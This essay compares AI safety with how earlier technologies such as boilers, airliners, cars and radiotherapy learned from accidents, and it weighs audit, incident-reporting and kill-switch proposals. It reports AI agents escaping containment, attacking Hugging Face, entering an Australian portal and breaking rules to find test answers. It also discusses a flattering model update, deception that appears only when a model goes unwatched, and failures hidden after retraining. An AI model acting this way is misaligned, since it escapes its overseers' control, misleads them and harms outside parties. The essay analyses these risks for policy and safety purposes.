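In November Altman called the Hugging Face incident a complete mistake but defended OpenAI's approach to developing AI. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), he said that releasing systems in stages is the only known way to make them safe, because some risks appear only in contact with the outside world. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that withholding a system until it was finished would be far more frightening. The company had also moved a quarter of its product engineers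 to safety work.

Releasing a system in stages can be sensible, as it is for a driverless fleet that starts small, but that doesn't excuse the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not released the research model mainly responsible and never intended to, and the attack happened during a test that should have had no contact with the outside world.

Learning in stages also requires a company to notice the early, smaller accidents. An agent entered the Australian portal three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, which could have been a useful warning, but OpenAI did not learn of the entry until four weeks after the attack ended.

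## What made the successes possible, and how much of it AI has

Companies were missing early warnings long before AI. AECL told a hospital that the Therac-25 could not have burned its patient, and airlines kept flying the 737 MAX after the first crash. The accident rate still fell for most of the older technologies, though at very different speeds:

| Case | Did the rate fall? | How long did it take? | What came before the fall? | Did it relapse? |
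|---|---|---|---|---|
| American steamboats | Deaths per mile fell by about 90% | About 30 years | Experience, better pumps, the 1852 law | Not by 1860 |
| British factory boilers | Yes, from the 1870s | About 70 years from the first high-pressure engines | Insurers' inspections | No sign of it |
| American factory boilers | Eventually | Decades longer than in Britain | Unclear | Unclear |
| Airliners | Deaths per boarding fell by about 97% | 50 years | Crash inquiries, better equipment, training | Only in single years, such as 2025 |
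| Flight-control software | Yes, after the A320's early crashes | About 35 years | Clearer displays, terrain warnings, training | Two 737 MAX crashes |
| American cars | Deaths per mile fell by about 95% | A century | Better roads and cars, seat-belt laws | Rose 28% from 2014 to 2021 |
| Anaesthesia | Perhaps eightfold | About 45 years | Studies of mistakes, monitors, better drugs | Not clearly |
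| Radiotherapy | Massive overdoses became rarer; smaller errors unknown | Unknown | Safeguards independent of the software | Smaller overdoses in several countries |
| Infusion pumps | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Repeated recalls |
| Waymo's taxis | Low from the start | Before launch | Tests with safety drivers | Recalls, but no clear rise in injuries |
| Chatbots and AI agents | No usable rate | Unknown | Retraining, closer monitoring | A flattering update, a second escape |

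The table mostly leaves out technologies that people abandoned, but it can still suggest what helped. Six conditions recur where harm fell:

- each accident was small enough for people to recover and try again;
- investigators could find the cause;
- someone independent looked for it;
- someone recorded exposure, such as flights or miles;
- the design was stable enough for old lessons to apply;
- someone had both the power and a reason to impose the fix.

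### Cases that don't fit

Every accident in the table was limited in size, so we can't learn from these histories what happens when one isn't. Small accidents alone are not enough to make software reliable. Infusion pumps harmed patients one at a time for years while serious software faults persisted. An accident can also be so small that people learn little from it. Hospitals using the Therac-25, for example, didn't know about each other's overdoses. An airliner crash is too big to ignore but small enough for the industry to survive.

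Finding the cause of a failure usually helps, but people have made machines safer without knowing the cause. Airlines went back to an older version of the A320's software while investigators were still unsure what had gone wrong, and AECL added a circuit that could stop the Therac-25's beam whatever the software did. BOAC had no such fallback when it modified its Comets based on a guess about the cause and put them back into service.

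Independent investigators matter most when the people in charge would rather not know about problems, as at AECL and Cruise. Waymo's engineers and American anaesthetists, by contrast, learned a great deal by studying their own mistakes. An independent investigator may also be unable to make others act on its advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had repeatedly urged the FAA to require equipment that lets pilots receive position signals directly from nearby aircraft. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* reports that the board did so after a mid-air collision in Alaska in 2019. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the 2025 collision near Washington would not have happened if the airliner had carried this equipment.

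In July 2026 Homendy was still asking Congress to end a months-long standoff over aviation safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). Yet the NTSB notes that when it made urgent recommendations about the airspace around the airport in March 2025, the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. Cost probably explains much of the difference, since keeping helicopters away from one airport is cheaper than equipping a whole fleet.

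People can also fix a machine without knowing how much others use it. British boilers became safer even though nobody had counted them, and Fritz Hager stopped using the Therac-25 without calculating an accident rate. But people need exposure figures to tell whether the fixes are working or which of two companies is safer.

A stable design can still change, as airliners and cars did a great deal while they became safer. A change is dangerous when it makes old experience irrelevant and nobody notices. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued that MCAS's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX, although the MAX's version differed in important ways. AECL had relied on the Therac-20's record in much the same way.

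The evidence is best for the last condition, that someone has the power to impose a fix and a reason to use it, because countries using the same technology had such different results. British insurers had to pay when a boiler exploded. Most American factories had nobody who had to pay in this way, and their death rate per boiler was about twelve times as high. But a rate can fall without anyone imposing a fix. American road deaths per mile fell almost as fast in the 45 years before the 1966 safety act as they did afterwards. Drivers, road builders and carmakers achieved the earlier decline without federal standards for cars, but most seat belts went unfastened until states began to fine people.

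### Driverless cars

Driverless cars meet most of the conditions. A crash usually involves only a few vehicles, and the car's sensors record what happened. The NTSB investigated the death in Tempe, companies have had to report crashes to federal regulators since 2021, and California suspended Cruise's permits.

The market may have helped as well. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and left the business. Tesla has also been aggressive, and they think it is too early to tell how that will affect it. They believe safety caused much of the difference in success. Four companies are too few to prove this, but losing its permits clearly hurt Cruise.

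For self-driving cars, the weak points are data on exposure (miles driven) and stable design. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and Waymo doesn't publish a crash rate for each software version. Regulators could address both by requiring every company to report its driverless miles by software version, which would cost little because the cars already record how far they travel. If one version had too few crashes to judge, regulators could then combine its data with data from similar versions.

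A company that sent a faulty update to its whole fleet overnight could also cause hundreds of crashes the next morning. Sending each update to a few cars first would limit the number of crashes.

### General-purpose AI

Chatbots and agents meet far fewer of the conditions. Their accidents have been limited so far, but little about the technology guarantees that this will continue, because an agent can act on any computer it can reach. Developers rarely publish how much their systems are used. They often replace or retrain their models, and they usually can't trace a bad answer to a particular fault.

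Better records would help investigators find the causes of failures. Kroll and colleagues recommend traceability, which lets an investigator follow a system's behaviour back to the decisions behind it. Software tools automatically save every version of a program, but developers seldom record their reasons for each change as thoroughly. After OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, for instance, an investigator could have asked who knew about the testers' doubts and who decided to release it anyway. Answering those questions doesn't require understanding the billions of numbers inside the model.

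Outsiders can investigate AI incidents mostly when the company lets them. Common Dreams quotes two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, as saying that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face breach had OpenAI's consent. Airlines don't have that choice. According to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*, Congress has charged the agency with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country.

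California now requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators might notice that staff are ignoring an alarm in time to prevent an accident, whereas an accident investigator arrives afterwards. But the company can remove the evaluators unless a law protects their position.

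The same month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. How much an outside auditor can establish also depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out any serious deception by the company. When the paper was written, in January 2026, the best existing practice had reached only the lowest level, and the top two were not yet feasible.

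Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. A boiler inspector could reasonably come back in a few months, but an AI auditor needs continuous monitoring and a rule for when old findings expire. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want companies to be prevented from shopping for a lenient auditor. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had a reason to be lenient, because their only income came from the owners of the boats they inspected.

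The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a practical difficulty with OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, which include outside audits. Some of the proposed duties depend on others that someone has to put in place first.

### An accident investigator for AI

Two bills in Congress would create something like the NTSB. Senator Ed Markey's bill would set up an independent five-member board that could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

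Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the other bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill would place a board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The board would vote on which incidents to investigate but could not regulate companies or assign liability.

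Neither limit is a serious weakness. The NTSB can't regulate anyone either, and witnesses may speak more freely when an inquiry isn't deciding whom to punish. Markey's board would be more independent, because a board inside CISA might have to examine CISA's own mistakes. But both bills focus on cybersecurity, so neither board would likely investigate a teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot.

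With a small staff, a board could examine only a few of the tens of thousands of recent AI security incidents in depth. If it studied only famous ones, it would learn little about the ordinary failures that come before them. Adding a random sample of minor incidents would help.

Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a leading company to shut down or restrict a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. This is the nearest equivalent to grounding an airliner. It would work best against dangers that last days or weeks. In the September escape, OpenAI's own staff took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, and a government department would probably have taken longer.

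The FRONTIER Act would make developers of the most capable models report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. It is part of a package that, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), would also override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress overrode the state laws and the federal duties were weakly enforced, developers might face less pressure than they do now.

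In July the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Vetting models in advance could prevent some accidents, but a regulator that approves a model has a reason to play down its later failures. American aviation handles this by keeping the NTSB, which investigates accidents, separate from the FAA, which certifies aircraft.

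#### Sharing near misses

A body modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team would look for hazards before they caused an accident. AI developers could tell each other how an agent got past a barrier, and each could check whether its own barriers had the same weakness. They could have done this in 2026, when, as LawAI notes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain agents within a few weeks of each other.

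Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a voluntary national hub for reporting AI incidents. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, expects that voluntary sharing between developers and the government will probably not be enough as developers come to have more to lose by being transparent. An article in Fortune argues that airlines learned that safety was good for business. An AI developer, however, may worry that a report will reveal its methods to a rival or show an attacker how to repeat the escape.

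Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI. NASA can make a pilot's report anonymous by removing the names, because thousands of other pilots could have written it. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so the details of a report might identify the company at once.

A supporter of federal reporting quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* suggests requiring reports of deaths and other serious events but keeping reports of near misses voluntary, which resembles the system in aviation. This would work better for AI if companies and their employees also had some protection when they reported promptly, as American pilots do. Without that protection, they may report mainly the accidents they couldn't have hidden.

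### What AI companies have failed to learn

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll and colleagues, takes its title from Ralph Nader's book and from a common measure of how well a model performs. It describes six lessons from earlier disasters that AI developers have not absorbed:

- organisations underestimate risks, especially those that arise when parts interact;
- they reward growth and speed more than safety;
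- they treat every deadline as urgent and save time on safety work;
- they discourage bad news;
- they assume that safe parts make a safe system;
- they leave operators and users to take the blame.

Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, suffered a run and collapsed. An AI company makes the same mistake if it rewrites a test when a model fails it, unless the test was faulty.

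Some of the other examples are weaker. Kroll and colleagues blame the 1968 loss of the submarine USS *Scorpion* on an overhaul that the Navy cut short, but the cause is still disputed. They also start with disasters and look back for bad habits. Many organisations rush without having a disaster, so these examples can't show how much a habit raises the risk.

Their most useful example for AI comes from the software industry. Engineers who keep large websites running agree on an "error budget" with their managers. If they commit to keeping a site working 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the site has been down that long, the team stops launching new features until it is reliable again. Managers can overrule this, but they have to explain why afterwards. Because the company agreed on the rule in advance, engineers don't have to win an argument about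 safety while under pressure to launch.

An AI company could similarly agree to stop a training run automatically if an agent reaches the outside internet without permission. The limit on such incidents should be zero, because a budget for failures makes sense for web pages that won't load but not for break-ins at other companies.

### Accidents that nobody survives

All these methods require people to survive an accident so that they can learn from it. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of existential risk from AI, partly because they think it distracts people from how real systems fail. It may be a distraction, but that doesn't answer the objection that an AI accident could leave no survivors.

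The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this objection in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. With such risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it, and could not rely on institutions developed in response to smaller, repeated disasters.

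The logic is hard to fault, but it applies only if AI could cause such a disaster. Bostrom thought AI could, if people built a superintelligent system and mistakenly gave it goals that led it to destroy them.

He also mentions an earlier danger of this kind. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely by experiment, so they had to rely on calculation. They had well-tested physics for that, but nobody yet has a comparable theory for predicting what a trained AI model will do.

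#### Yudkowsky's first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the objection to AI in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Above some level of ability, an AI system with the wrong goals would kill everyone.
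2. Developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, which would not kill everyone.
3. Some dangerous problems will not appear in weaker systems, or will return after a repair that seemed to work.
4. Developers therefore have to succeed on the "first critical try" above that level.

Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and could retry after every failure. He accepts that trial and error works in general but denies that it will be available for AI. He also thinks waiting would only delay a dangerous system, because other developers would eventually build one.

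Much depends on the third step. Engineers could trust a boiler test because a boiler performs the same whether or not an inspector is present. A sufficiently capable AI system might behave well during tests and differently once it could do so without consequences. If so, a good test result would be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

#### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would hand so much power to an untested system. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that bad at interpreting instructions would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

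They expect AI to spread slowly, over decades, where mistakes could do serious harm, which would give institutions time to adapt. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, companies could give each AI system access only to what it needs, and governments could build early-warning systems and protect whistleblowers. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and think developers have advantages in solving it, such as being able to examine a model from the inside.

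They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They allow for exceptions, such as a company that might become so powerful that its accident would cause much else to fail, and they exclude military AI from their analysis.

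Their view holds only if people test AI in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones, and if the danger comes mainly from using AI rather than from developing it. The attack on Hugging Face counts against the second condition, because the model mainly responsible was unreleased. OpenAI was only testing it, and nobody had decided to trust it with an important job. But the attack did limited damage, people discovered it, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, much as a believer in resilience would expect.

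#### Will small failures give warning?

If AI improves gradually, some system will probably attempt something dangerous and fail before any system can succeed. The failed attempt would give developers a warning they could survive. The chance of this depends on how many generations of AI come between the first system that would try and the first that could succeed.

Suppose each of those generations has a 30% chance of a visible but harmless failure. The chance of at least one warning is then 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, with five generations, compared with 30% with one. These numbers are invented, but they show why both sides care so much about whether AI will improve in small steps or in one large jump. If more capable systems are also better at hiding their failures, the chance of a warning is lower.

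A warning helps only if people act on it and repair the right thing. Airlines lost another Comet, a DC-10 and a second 737 MAX after alarming events with the same type of aircraft. OpenAI's agents escaped again in September despite the new safeguards. A developer who retrains a model by penalising visible misbehaviour may also teach it to misbehave in ways that are harder to detect.

The escapes of 2026 show that developers can't reliably contain their agents, but they are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's first step. The agents in July and September seem to have been looking for test answers and a blogger's name. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task is dangerous, but its behavior falls far short of showing that a more capable one would try to kill everyone.

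Deception is better evidence on the third step. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some of it in leading models. Yudkowsky uses deception to illustrate problems that appear late. He reasons that if its timing were typical of the problems superintelligence will bring, about half of those problems would first appear after deception does. Seeing deception early gives researchers a chance to study it in systems too weak to do great harm, but they still can't tell from it how many other problems are to come.

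Researchers could test the disagreement more directly by predicting, before each new generation of models, which failures will appear and which repairs will hold. If the predictions were usually right, experience with weaker systems would deserve more trust, while repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky's view. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest watching how quickly people adopt AI for important tasks. If businesses and governments began giving agents unsupervised control of such tasks within months of a model's release, the gradual testing that their argument relies on would not be happening.
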